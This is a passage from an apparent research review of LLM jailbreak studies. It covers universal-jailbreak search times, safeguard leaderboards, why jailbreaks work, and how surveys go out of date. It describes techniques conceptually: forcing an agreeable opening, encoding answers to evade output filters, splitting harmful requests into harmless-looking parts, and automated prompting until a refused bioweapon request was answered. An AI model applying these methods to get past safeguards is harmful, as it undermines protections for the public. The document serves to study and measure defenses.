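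According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), companies design some safeguards for a single category of misuse. Categories with few harmless uses are also easier to protect, because blocking them affects ordinary users less. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky examples in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, where much of the same work is also useful for defense. However, OpenAI chose difficult examples, and those in one domain may have been harder than those in the other. Protection also varies within domains. The institute found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

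Robustness also differs between providers. Davies says that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's latest model and about 5 hours to jailbreak another's. Open-weight models are much harder to protect because an attacker who has the weights can train away refusals and switch off any external classifiers.

More capable models are not reliably safer. Using attacks from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. A linear fit to GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. A survey author therefore can't use a new model's capability ranking to estimate how well it resists jailbreaks.

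### Time to find a universal jailbreak

The UK institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. Researchers can still compare these systems by how long a determined expert needs to break them, but not by whether the expert can succeed.

Let T be the working time until an expert finds a universal jailbreak, and let b be the time allowed. The chance of success is

S(b) = Pr(T ≤ b)

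The UK AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests for biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system and over 7 hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. A success rate measured at a single time budget can hide this improvement completely. The experts would have broken only the earlier system in one hour but both in eight, assuming that "over 7 hours" means less than eight.

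Low success rates can mislead in the opposite direction, by making vulnerable models seem safe. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts against 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviors. Every model proved vulnerable, even though only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, assuming each behavior came from a separate attempt.

The institute's published times now cover several systems and two main domains:

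| Source date | System | Domain | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed, earlier release | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often "within hours" |

The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. OpenAI writes that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing for GPT-5.6, but does not say exactly how long they took to find. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block those jailbreaks before launch, and the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

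These entries do not form a trend, because the earlier times are for biology and the later ones for cybersecurity. The GPT-5.6 testers could also see much of what the safeguards were doing, and someone without that information would probably have needed longer.

Search times can also differ by chance. Suppose that experts have the same probability of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work. The chance that two independent searches on the same system differ by a factor of r or more is then 2 / (1 + r). For searches of five and seven hours, r is 1.4 and the chance is 83%, so the difference would not show that one system is harder to jailbreak than another. For a factor of 40, the chance is about 5%. The institute's explanation also makes the 40-fold difference easier to believe. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack.

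Davies calls this measure "a pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes do not include the time somebody spent inventing the public attack. If the seven-hour jailbreak became public and the provider did not block it, the next person might need only minutes. The measure also does not account for experience. Davies's team had practiced for two years, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

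Expert hours also leave out automated work. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes Davies's team asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it answered. Two teams could report the same number of expert hours but use very different amounts of computing. OpenAI's automated search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single graphics processor. A useful entry would therefore list staff time, computing and access separately.

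Neither time nor success rate measures the harm a jailbreak causes. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model may comply with a request but give information that is inaccurate or that a novice can't use.

### How survey categories have changed

Four surveys already discussed show how far the categories have moved since 2023.

| Survey | How it organizes the field | What is hard to place |
|---|---|---|
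| Shayegani and colleagues (2023) | Text-only models, models that accept images, and larger systems; white-box or black-box attackers | Reasoning effort and grey-box tests |
| Mao and colleagues (2025) | Adds agents; sorts attacks by stage and access, and defenses by whether they check input, output or both | Checks on reasoning, internal activations or accounts |
| Chen and colleagues (January 2026) | Attacks, defenses and evaluation | One result for an attack on several defenses together |
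| Hong and colleagues (updated May 2026) | Results that belong to a full configuration of model, attack, defense, requests, judge and settings | Hours of expert work |

The 2023 survey already had a place for larger systems, so it partly anticipated agents. But agents can change who the attacker is and what counts as a successful attack, as well as what is being attacked. A survey that adds a chapter on agents but keeps its old table columns can't show these changes.

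The approach of Hong and colleagues is the easiest to adapt. Reasoning effort can go under settings, and a full set of safeguards can go under defense. The tables become larger, though, with many empty cells, because few papers report everything. This also makes a survey harder for newcomers to read, and the simple list of attack types in the 2023 survey is still a better introduction to how jailbreaks work.

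### The case for keeping the old categories

A skeptic could reply that the new attacks are old ones in new settings. An instruction hidden in an email and a jailbreak typed into a chat window both exploit a model's tendency to follow text it should ignore. If the techniques stay the same, survey authors could keep their categories and just note where each attack took place.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026), and combined them into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters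 of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The results for Grok and Gemini support the skeptic. Old techniques still worked on models from 2026, so a survey that described them would still have been useful. The expert-guided attacks also did far better than random combinations, so knowing how the techniques fit together helped.

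GPT-5.6 Sol is the harder case because none of the 1,500 combinations gave a universal jailbreak, yet the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests on GPT-5.6. Its testers may have used new techniques or adapted old ones using their grey-box access. OpenAI had also worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards than the institute did. OpenAI does not describe the institute's methods, so the skeptic could still be right that they were familiar.

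Even so, to predict whether an attack on Sol would succeed, a reader would need to know which safeguards were running, what the testers could see and how much effort they spent, as well as the technique used. The old categories still help explain attacks, but a survey comparing the robustness of current systems also needs the new ones.

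## Which findings of an early survey still hold

New models, attacks and safeguards affect some statements in a survey more than others. The October 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues is a useful test case because its statements range from success rates to definitions, and researchers have had three years to check them.

### How fast different claims are likely to age

Iacono divides claims about generative AI into four types according to how soon they are likely to need an update:

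| Type of claim | Examples | Expected aging |
|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities and rankings | Accuracy, leaderboard positions, claims that AI can or can't do something | Fast after a major new model or a change in the test setup |
| Behavior of deployed systems | Refusals, routing, cost | Fast when the provider changes the product or its policies |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of failure, effects of prompts, behavior of judges | Varies, since a pattern may persist when the scores change |
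| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption | Often slower, but still partly dependent on the model |

Iacono has not validated this proposal. Later studies would need to test, for example, whether different reviewers classify the same claim the same way. Reviewers could disagree about jailbreak results, because an attack success rate looks like a capability score, but on a hosted model it also depends on the provider's filters, which are part of a deployed system.

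The table below applies the four types to six claims from the survey.

| Claim in the survey | Evidence in 2023 | Type | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-written jailbreaks succeed 64.8% to 89.0% of the time, depending on the model | One study of five models | Capability or ranking | Outdated for GPT-3.5, mostly untested for the others |
| GPT-4 resists jailbreaks better than GPT-3.5 | 78 prompts with 40 questions | Capability or ranking | Narrows it |
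| External filters barely help | Tests of three filters | Deployed system | Overturns it as a general claim |
| Developers can't keep up with automated attacks by patching | An argument from how the attacks work | Forecast, no clear type | Narrows it |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks | Definitions and examples | Category, no clear type | Confirms it |
| Jailbreaks exploit competing objectives and mismatched generalization | New attacks based on this explanation, tested on three models | Mechanism | Supports it in part |

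One survey can illustrate how surveys go out of date, but it isn't enough to estimate how quickly they do. Checking different claims could also have made this survey look better or worse.

The survey makes almost no claims about people and institutions, so we can't tell from it whether such claims last longer. The closest example is that users' jailbreak prompts became shorter and more toxic between December 2022 and May 2023, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to growing experience. Piet and colleagues found that popular jailbreaks changed fairly slowly during 2023, but this doesn't show whether the prompts kept getting shorter.

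### Success rates and rankings

The survey's success rate for GPT-3.5 stopped applying to new versions within weeks, when OpenAI released the November 2023 snapshot. The 89.0% success rate for Dolly, a small open model, should hold for much longer, because anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the test. But Dolly also answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak. The jailbreak prompts added only 3.3 percentage points, so the 89.0% mostly reflects how rarely Dolly refused anything and is one of the least informative figures about jailbreaks.

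The claim that GPT-4 was more robust than GPT-3.5 came from Liu and colleagues. Shayegani and colleagues first write that it is unclear whether GPT-4 was fundamentally safer or OpenAI had trained it on known jailbreak prompts. A few paragraphs later, they call this training the likely reason. If so, GPT-4's advantage could disappear as soon as OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 similar training.

Later results are consistent with this. After February 2024, human-written jailbreaks mostly failed on the GPT-3.5 alias but often still worked on the GPT-4 alias, so testing both with these prompts would probably have shown GPT-3.5 to be more robust. But when Evertz and colleagues tried to extract a secret key, GPT-4 Turbo leaked it less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The survey's ranking therefore holds for some snapshots and attacks, but not for the two model names in general.

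Under the heading "Bigger Is Not Better!", the survey also argues that larger models follow instructions better, so they should be more likely to follow an attacker's instructions too. In one study it cites, less powerful OpenAI models resisted prompt injection better than a stronger one. In another, attackers using fewer than 20 queries extracted the hidden system prompt from Vicuna-13B in 73.1% of cases, from GPT-4 in 81.9% and from GPT-3.5 in 89%. These rates don't rise steadily with capability, since GPT-4 leaked its prompt less often than GPT-3.5.

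Newer results contradict the claim that more capable models are generally easier to attack. Gray Swan's indirect prompt injections succeeded less often on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness to jailbreaks. A narrower version of the claim still holds for disguised requests, which a model has to understand before it can answer. Hong and colleagues saw some small models fail to understand them.

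### Filters and patches

Shayegani and colleagues thought external filters performed badly partly because their developers had trained them on too few kinds of harmful text. This suggests that better filters could work, and later tests of output filters and of GPT-5.6's safeguards support that idea. The survey's conclusion that filters perform badly was reasonable for the three filters from 2023 but wrong for filters in general.

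The survey's more theoretical objection to output filters has lasted better. Glukhov and colleagues argued that an attacker can ask a model to write its answer in a code that the filter doesn't recognize but the attacker can decode. A filter that reads only the finished text will always have this weakness. The argument shows that such a filter can fail, but not how often attackers will succeed. It also applies less directly to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI's classifiers also examine the model's internal activations. These might reveal what an encoded answer is about, although a clever attacker could perhaps disguise that too.

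The survey's forecast about patching, headed "The Whack-A-Mole Game Doesn't Work Anymore!", relies on an argument by Zou and colleagues, who created the GCG attack. GCG can automatically produce many different suffixes to add to a request, so blocking them one at a time achieves little.

Developers seem to have had some success against whole methods since then. GCG failed on some newer models that Souly and colleagues tested. But the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests. So the forecast was too pessimistic about particular automated attacks, but right that fixing known attacks doesn't stop new ones.

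### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

According to the survey, a jailbreak gets around a provider's restrictions on a model, while a prompt injection replaces the model's intended task by making it treat data as instructions. The survey also separates direct from indirect injections, as OpenAI still does in 2026, so this part needs new examples more than new definitions.

Another of the survey's categories, "Multi-Agent Systems", now suggests a different subject. The section is mostly about federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without exchanging their private data. In the attack it describes, one malicious participant out of seven sends corrupted updates to the central server. Three years later, a reader would expect a section with this title to cover language model agents that work together. Shayegani and colleagues did foresee that a compromised agent could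 mislead others, but they mention it in the part on prompt injection.

Definitions and categories don't fit well into Iacono's four types. A definition can remain correct while readers start using the word for something else, so a survey author has to check the vocabulary as well as the results.

### Why jailbreaks work

The survey's main explanation comes from *Jailbroken*, an earlier paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

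Competing objectives result from the way developers train a chatbot. It first learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, and also to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that sets these aims against each other, for example by telling the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model's training favors following it. The model then writes its answer one token at a time:

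P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token in a model's answer depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the answer opens agreeably, a helpful continuation is more likely than a refusal, even though the model's safety training hasn't changed. Asking the model to avoid the usual words of refusal has a similar effect.

Mismatched generalization happens because a model learns from far more kinds of text than its safety training covers. It may understand a request in an unusual language or encoding without having learned to refuse requests in that form. This explains why the encoded request got past GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. Making a model larger doesn't fix this and may make new attacks possible. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model, which they called safety-capability parity.

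The researchers also used the explanation to design new attacks, including the combined ones with the 100% success rate. These worked just as well on Claude v1.3. Claude had resisted role-playing jailbreaks shared online, but it also refused harmless role-play, so it seems to have learned to avoid role-play more than harmful content. Designing new attacks that work is better evidence for an explanation than sorting known attacks.

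### Recent evidence for and against the explanation

Researchers still use these ideas. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into the same two groups, and *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) presents them as background to a study of how jailbreaks work inside a model. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied them to models that also accept images. Their continued use shows that the two groups are convenient, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is correct.

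*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports a more direct test of mismatched generalization. It combines attack techniques that a model can resist individually, on the assumption that the combinations are less like anything in the safety training, and presents the results as supporting evidence.

Some earlier results also fit this pattern. Old jailbreaks that had nearly stopped working on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 worked more often after automatic rewording. The detector that Piet and colleagues trained on users' prompts missed most of the successful jailbreaks generated by two automated methods. This detector was a separate program with a single task, so the problem can't be specific to chatbots' safety training. It may affect any safeguard that learns from a limited set of examples.

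However, a model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that translated requests often got past refusals but rarely produced real help. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), which studied models that attackers had trained further, found the same tendency with ciphers and less common languages. Mismatched generalization thus explains missing refusals better than it explains why some jailbreaks produce dangerous answers. *Jailbreak-Tuning* also warns that these attacks may become more dangerous as models get better at such languages and codes.

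Other researchers consider the two-part explanation incomplete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for some failures are not well enough understood and adds a third cause, a lack of robustness. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes attacks that change the context, disguise the request or disturb the model's internal safety-related signals, and concludes that several mechanisms are involved.

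*Attention Slipping* (2025) examines attention, the calculation that determines how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The researchers replaced a growing share of each jailbreak prompt, from none to all of it, with a meaningless placeholder, and tracked attention and attack success for three kinds of attack on four models. This was meant to imitate, in reverse, how a failed prompt gradually becomes a successful one, which is hard to observe directly for most attacks. But damaging a prompt can make it fail for many reasons, so a simultaneous change in attention doesn't prove that attention was the cause. Even if it was, the finding might only describe in more detail what happens inside a model when its objectives compete.

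Mismatched generalization is also almost impossible to refute as an explanation after the fact, because when a jailbreak gets past a model's safety training, the training has more or less by definition failed to generalize to that input. The explanation is informative only when it helps researchers predict which new inputs will work. A success rate is much easier to prove wrong, which may be one reason the explanation has outlasted the survey's numbers.

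Competing objectives also explain less of a modern system's behavior than they did in 2023. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol worked almost perfectly with blocking switched off, but failed completely with the final safeguards in place. Competing objectives may explain why the model answered, but not why the attack failed against the whole system.

The idea that claims about mechanisms outlast numerical results therefore holds only loosely for this survey. The explanation by Wei and colleagues is still useful, but the claim that bigger models are easier to attack, which also concerned a mechanism, has not held up well. A claim about a mechanism may last longer if the part of the system it describes stays the same. In one test in the survey, an image that attacked LLaVA kept working after LLaVA's language model changed from Vicuna to Llama 2. The attack targeted the component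 that reads images, which had not changed.

### The argument that the main problems persist

Shayegani and colleagues left open whether adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks, would ever protect it against all of them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic about this. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, they argue that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image classifiers.

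In a common test of image classifiers, the attacker may change each color value only slightly:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i

Here xᵢ is a value in the original image and x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the altered image, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered image the wrong label. Everyone works on the same problem, developers can sometimes prove that a defense holds within the limit, and attackers can search for the worst image automatically. Researchers still have not solved the problem after a decade.

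Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because developers want the model to avoid harmful answers on every input. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so developers can't prove that a defense works and have to train against known attacks or add filters. People still find some of the best attacks, so automated tests can't easily check a defense thoroughly. A defense can also appear better than it is if its filter resembles the judge, because the filter blocks the answers that the judge would count as successful attacks, while harmful answers that neither detects get through.

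The 2023 survey described how an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Rando and colleagues later make the same point in reply to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image recognition, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier has to label every image correctly.

They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but distinguish average-case from worst-case robustness. If h(x) is the probability of a harmful answer to input x, the two measures of risk are:

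average risk = E[h(x)]  
worst-case risk = max h(x)

E[h(x)] is the average over a chosen set of inputs, and max h(x) is the highest value for any possible input. A company could reduce the average from 10% to 0.1% while the maximum stayed near 100%, because a single prompt still worked. The survey cites a proof by Wolf and colleagues that if training leaves even a slight probability of bad behavior, some prompt will reliably produce it. The proof still applies to new models that meet its assumptions, but it covers only the model, not the classifiers around it.

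Measurements in heavily guarded domains are the main evidence against the paper's title, especially the 40-fold increase in the time the UK institute's experts needed and FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both groups were looking for particularly damaging prompts, so their results reflect more than better average behavior. They show that such prompts have become harder to find, which the maximum of h(x) doesn't measure.

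Rando and colleagues are right so far that such prompts still exist, because the institute has broken every system it tested. Whether the extra effort needed to find them counts as progress depends on the attacker. An amateur may give up after an hour, but a well-funded group can keep going until it finds one that works. The gains are also largest in a few areas where companies have focused.

Rando and colleagues are also concerned that the systems behind these gains are complex and partly secret, so outside researchers can't test them rigorously or learn exactly why they work. The institute's detailed access to GPT-5.6 reduces this problem, but other teams don't have that access and can't repeat its tests. Rando and colleagues still accept that layered defenses have clearly helped to protect users, so a survey that cited only their paper's title would overstate their conclusion.

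## Dated claims and living reviews

Many surveys are never updated, so the easiest way to help them stay accurate is to word the first version carefully. When survey authors report success rates or make claims about deployed systems, they can state when they stopped searching for papers, give the model snapshot and test date for each number, and describe past results in the past tense. They can also name an event that should prompt someone to recheck the claim.

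### Rewriting one claim

Suppose that a survey contains the sentence "User-written jailbreaks bypass GPT-3.5's safety training about 70% of the time." If the authors had stopped searching on January 31, 2024, they could have written this dated version instead:

> Shen and colleagues (2023) tested 55 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 snapshot of March 1, 2023, the prompts succeeded for 68.5% of questions on average, compared with 41.0% for the same kind of question without a jailbreak. On the snapshot of November 6, 2023, their average success rate was 10.3%. [Test dates, or "test dates not reported".] Our search for papers ended on January 31, 2024. This entry will need rechecking if OpenAI points the GPT-3.5 alias to a different snapshot.

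OpenAI switched the alias on February 16, sixteen days after this hypothetical cut-off. The entry would still have been true, and a reader aware of the switch would have known not to rely on the entry for the current model.

The new version is several times as long as the original sentence. Authors can save space by giving the search cut-off date once, at the start of the survey, and putting model snapshots and test dates in table columns. They will have to write "not reported" in many cells. *Frontier Lag* checked 3,052 full-text papers for details such as reasoning mode, tools and prompting strategy, and only 36 (1.2%) gave every detail that applied to the model tested. Few of those papers are likely to be about jailbreaks, but jailbreak papers probably have gaps too.

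People who cite the survey can also drop its careful wording and turn a dated entry back into a claim about "language models". *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Authors can make such rewording less likely by naming the models and dates in the abstract, since many readers read only that.

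An event such as a new snapshot is a good trigger for rechecking if someone notices it, but a provider may change a system silently, so a fixed review date is a useful backup. Iacono plans to review his own paper on July 17, 2027, or earlier if someone expands his sample of studies or new evidence changes his recommendations.

### Two reporting proposals from 2026

*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist, called VERSIO-AI, for papers that test language models. Three of the items form a minimum called the Core 3: the exact model version, the kind of claim being made (for example, about the best available models or about a cheaper tier), and whether reasoning was switched on. The researchers estimate that most authors could provide all three in about two sentences, and they suggest that journals reject without peer review any paper that lacks them.

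Iacono's proposal starts with Model Facts, a longer record of the test conditions. The table compares the fields in both proposals with the seven things an attack success rate depends on. For VERSIO-AI, it uses the titles of the checklist items.

| Factor | VERSIO-AI | Model Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Prompting strategy covers part of it | No separate field |
| Model version | Exact identifier | Exact model or snapshot |
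| Safeguards | No separate item | System prompt; routing and refusals if the researchers can see them |
| Test requests | No separate item | No separate field |
| Attempt budget | Number of runs per item | Number of repetitions |
| Judge | No separate item | Judge model |
| Date | Date or period of testing | Dates of testing |

Neither list is enough for a jailbreak paper. Someone could follow VERSIO-AI fully and still omit the judge, although changing the judge can turn a 96% success rate into 2.7%. The Core 3 also omits the test date, which is essential for hosted models. A separate specification for the checklist makes a missing test date or model version a reason for rejection, but it leaves out the other two Core 3 items. The researchers say they haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

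Iacono also suggests that when a journal accepts a paper, its authors add a "frontier note" that lists relevant models and system changes since they collected the data and explains which conclusions these might affect. Survey authors could do this without running any experiments. For important claims that are likely to change, Iacono recommends a "sentinel bridge", in which researchers choose a small set of cases in advance and rerun only those on a newer model. They would then publish the result as a dated supplement and leave the original analysis intact.

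A small rerun can detect only large changes. With 20 test requests, a measured success rate can have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A rerun of that size would almost certainly detect a drop like the one on GPT-3.5, from 67% to 10%, but could easily miss one from 67% to 55%. Iacono recommends choosing difficult cases or ones particularly important for safety, so researchers have to compare the new result with the old result on those same cases, not with the old overall average.

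Both proposals are untested. In September 2026, VERSIO-AI opened version 1.2 to comments for 60 days, and it expects to revise at least two items, including the one on sampling and the number of runs. It plans another audit in 2028 to see whether reporting has changed, though a change alone wouldn't show that the checklist caused it. Iacono says that his recommendations are not validated standards and that researchers still need to find out whether small reruns predict the results of full ones. Both proposals are for papers that report experiments, so survey authors would have to adapt them.

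### How a living review works

In a living review, the authors commit to updating the text as new evidence appears. The idea comes from medicine, where Cochrane, which reviews health research, has published guidance for living systematic reviews (Cochrane, 2019). In a systematic review, the authors decide on a question, a search method and selection rules in advance. Most jailbreak surveys are narrative reviews, whose authors choose and organize papers more freely.

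Cochrane's *Living systematic reviews*, a page for review authors, defines a living systematic review as one whose team monitors the evidence continually, in practice by searching every month, and adds important new evidence immediately. According to the summary of *Living systematic reviews: a living 'how to' guide*, authors also describe in advance when they will add evidence and when they will take the review out of "living mode". *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for reporting such reviews.

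The team running a living review of jailbreak defenses might repeat the same saved searches on the first of each month and screen the new papers. They could include only papers that identify the model version and the judge used in their tests. They would immediately add the papers that pass to a public list, so readers could find them before the team had fully assessed them.

Some results, such as a successful adaptive attack on a defense that the review calls robust, would then trigger a revision. The authors would publish a new numbered version with a dated note on the changes. Less important papers could wait for the next scheduled revision. Old versions would stay online because other researchers may have cited them.

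Reviewers can search for new studies often without rewriting the review each time. A Cochrane team that searched monthly for two years published three full updates in that time.

If authors search every m months and need p months to assess and publish what they find, and if papers appear at a steady rate, a relevant paper waits on average

average wait = m/2 + p

The average wait before a new paper appears in the review is 1.5 months with monthly searches and one month of work, and 12 months with a yearly edition that takes six months to prepare.

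The monthly workload could still be large. If about 11 jailbreak papers appear each month, as they did from 2022 to 2024, and only 17% of search results are relevant, as in the search for *Frontier Lag*, keeping up would mean screening about 65 results a month.

F1000Research, which publishes living reviews, asks authors to justify the format and refers them to Cochrane's guidance. The format suits questions that matter for decisions, when the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer. The robustness of current defenses would usually meet these conditions, but the definition of a jailbreak would not. Authors could therefore keep only one table or chapter of a survey up to date.

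Living reviews also need a rule for stopping. An author might stop updating an entry when the provider withdraws the model, or end the whole review after missing two scheduled searches. The author should then state in the last version that updates have ended. Otherwise, readers may think that nothing important has happened since.

### When new evidence should trigger a revision

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, studied when new evidence became important enough to justify updating a medical review. They took 100 reviews from 1995 to 2005 that combined the results of clinical trials statistically, and looked for later trials on the same questions. They counted a signal for updating if the later trials made a main result gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the size of the effect by at least half:

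|E_new − E_old| / |E_old| ≥ 0.5

E_old is the effect in the original review, and E_new is the effect after adding the new trials. The same rule applied to any result on deaths.

Shojania and colleagues also looked for changes that these numbers might not show, such as evidence of harm or a better treatment. They compared the wording of the original review with that of newer reviews, clinical guidelines, textbooks and "pivotal" trials. Shojania (2007) defines a pivotal trial as one that was at least three times as large as the previous largest trial or appeared in one of five leading medical journals.

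Let S(t) be the share of reviews without any signal t years after publication. Shojania and colleagues found these values:

| Years after publication | Reviews without a signal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 5.5 | 50% |

Seven of the 100 reviews were thus already out of date when they appeared. Reviews in cardiovascular medicine received a signal for updating at about three times the rate of others, but no feature of a review significantly predicted whether it would need an update within two years. A fixed two-year schedule would have been too slow for 23 reviews and unnecessary for many others. This is a good reason to search regularly and revise only when something important turns up. The best search method tested found most of the important new trials, with a median of 71 records to screen per review.

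We can't use these times to predict how long a jailbreak survey will stay current, because a provider can change a model before anyone publishes a new study, while the drug in a medical trial stays the same. A numerical trigger is easier to transfer. Between the June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of the 55 jailbreak prompts fell by 85% of its June value, well over the 50% threshold. Between March and June it fell by only 2%.

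The threshold works badly for very low and very high success rates. In tests by Evertz and colleagues, GPT-4o's leak rate doubled between two snapshots, but only from one leak to two. At the high end, a rise from 60% to 85% is a relative increase of only 42% and would not trigger an update, even though the attack now fails much less often. A jailbreak review would need to combine the relative change with a minimum difference in percentage points and a minimum number of tests. Some findings would deserve a revision regardless of any threshold, such as the first universal jailbreak for a system that had resisted earlier attempts.

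### How often authors keep living reviews up to date

The COVID-19 pandemic led many medical researchers to start living reviews. *Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (Fok, Siu and Weld, 2025) cites an analysis of living reviews on COVID-19, which found that most were never updated after they were first published.

Other counts are less discouraging. In a sample of 52 living reviews, 28 of them on COVID-19, authors had updated 31 (60%) by the end of 2021. The other 21 had gone an average of 25 months without an update. Authors updated the COVID-19 reviews sooner than the rest. In *How often should “living” systematic reviews be updated*, 120 of 164 living reviews reported updates. Those 164 reviews date from 2020 to 2022, and most are on COVID-19.

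These studies used different samples and stopped counting at different times. A review published shortly before a count ended had little time to be updated, so some reviews that looked abandoned may have been updated later. The studies show that many living reviews went a long time without an update, but they don't establish whether most authors kept their promise.

*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) examined 279 versions of 76 living reviews. Most teams published their updates on schedule, but some later fell behind. Of the 19 reviews with a planned update interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times that interval without a new version. None of the 76 reviews included a notice that it had been retired. A reader could not tell whether a team was late or had stopped updating, so the date of the last search is more informative than the word "living"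 in a title.

Many of these reviews had advantages that a jailbreak survey may lack. COVID-19 was urgent, and 62% of the 76 reviews named a source of funding. Even so, participants in Cochrane's evaluation of its first living reviews had trouble with publication processes and worried about the continuing workload and the lack of long-term resources. They thought a motivated team, machine learning and volunteer screeners could make the work manageable, and that the method might save time in the long run.

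### Why computing researchers rarely update surveys

Fok and colleagues interviewed 11 researchers who had written computing surveys published between 2022 and 2024. Seven were doctoral students, and each interview lasted about an hour. The surveys covered topics including hardware security, video analysis and housing services, so the results don't describe jailbreak research specifically.

The survey authors thought that updates would help readers but expected little academic credit for them. Recognition came mainly from the first publication, and revisions took time away from new work. Some had updated their surveys during peer review because reviewers asked for newer papers or because they feared reviewers would. This pressure disappears after publication, when the survey starts to reach most of its readers.

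The original team may also have broken up by then, and its working methods can be hard to reconstruct. Several authors found papers through colleagues or by following particular research groups. One removed papers that he suspected described the same prototype as another paper, and called this more of an art than an algorithm. A new team that repeated only the recorded keyword search could get a different set of papers without being able to tell whether the field had changed or only the way papers were selected.

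Adding even one result can require changes throughout a survey. Suppose a new adaptive attack breaks a defense the survey describes as robust. The authors have to add the result to a table, recalculate any average that includes it, redraw the chart, and revise the paragraph about the defense, and perhaps the conclusion and abstract. If they miss one, the survey will contradict itself. One interviewee said he would make such changes in batches, which saves work but makes readers wait longer.

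Adding a new category takes even more work. One author explained that adding a new label for classifying papers meant going back to all of them. If Hong and colleagues wanted to record reasoning effort for their 272 studies, at 15 minutes per study, they would spend 68 hours before changing any text.

Most of the interviewees expected their categories to last for several years, and one doubted that his field would produce completely new methods. In jailbreak research, agents and layered safeguards made some old categories inadequate much sooner. Another interviewee would add a section for a new topic with 20 or more papers, but not for one with five. This keeps a survey tidy, but in a security survey, a short section on a new kind of attack could be useful long before 20 papers exist.

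Fok and colleagues' sample is small. Only 11 of the 128 authors they invited took part, all of them in the United States or Canada, and they described their work from memory. But Shojania and colleagues found a similar pattern almost two decades earlier in a survey of organizations that produce or fund medical reviews. About 80% considered updating highly important, yet 68% had no formal policy for it. The organizations also named a lack of academic credit and resources as obstacles.

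### Which tasks AI could take over

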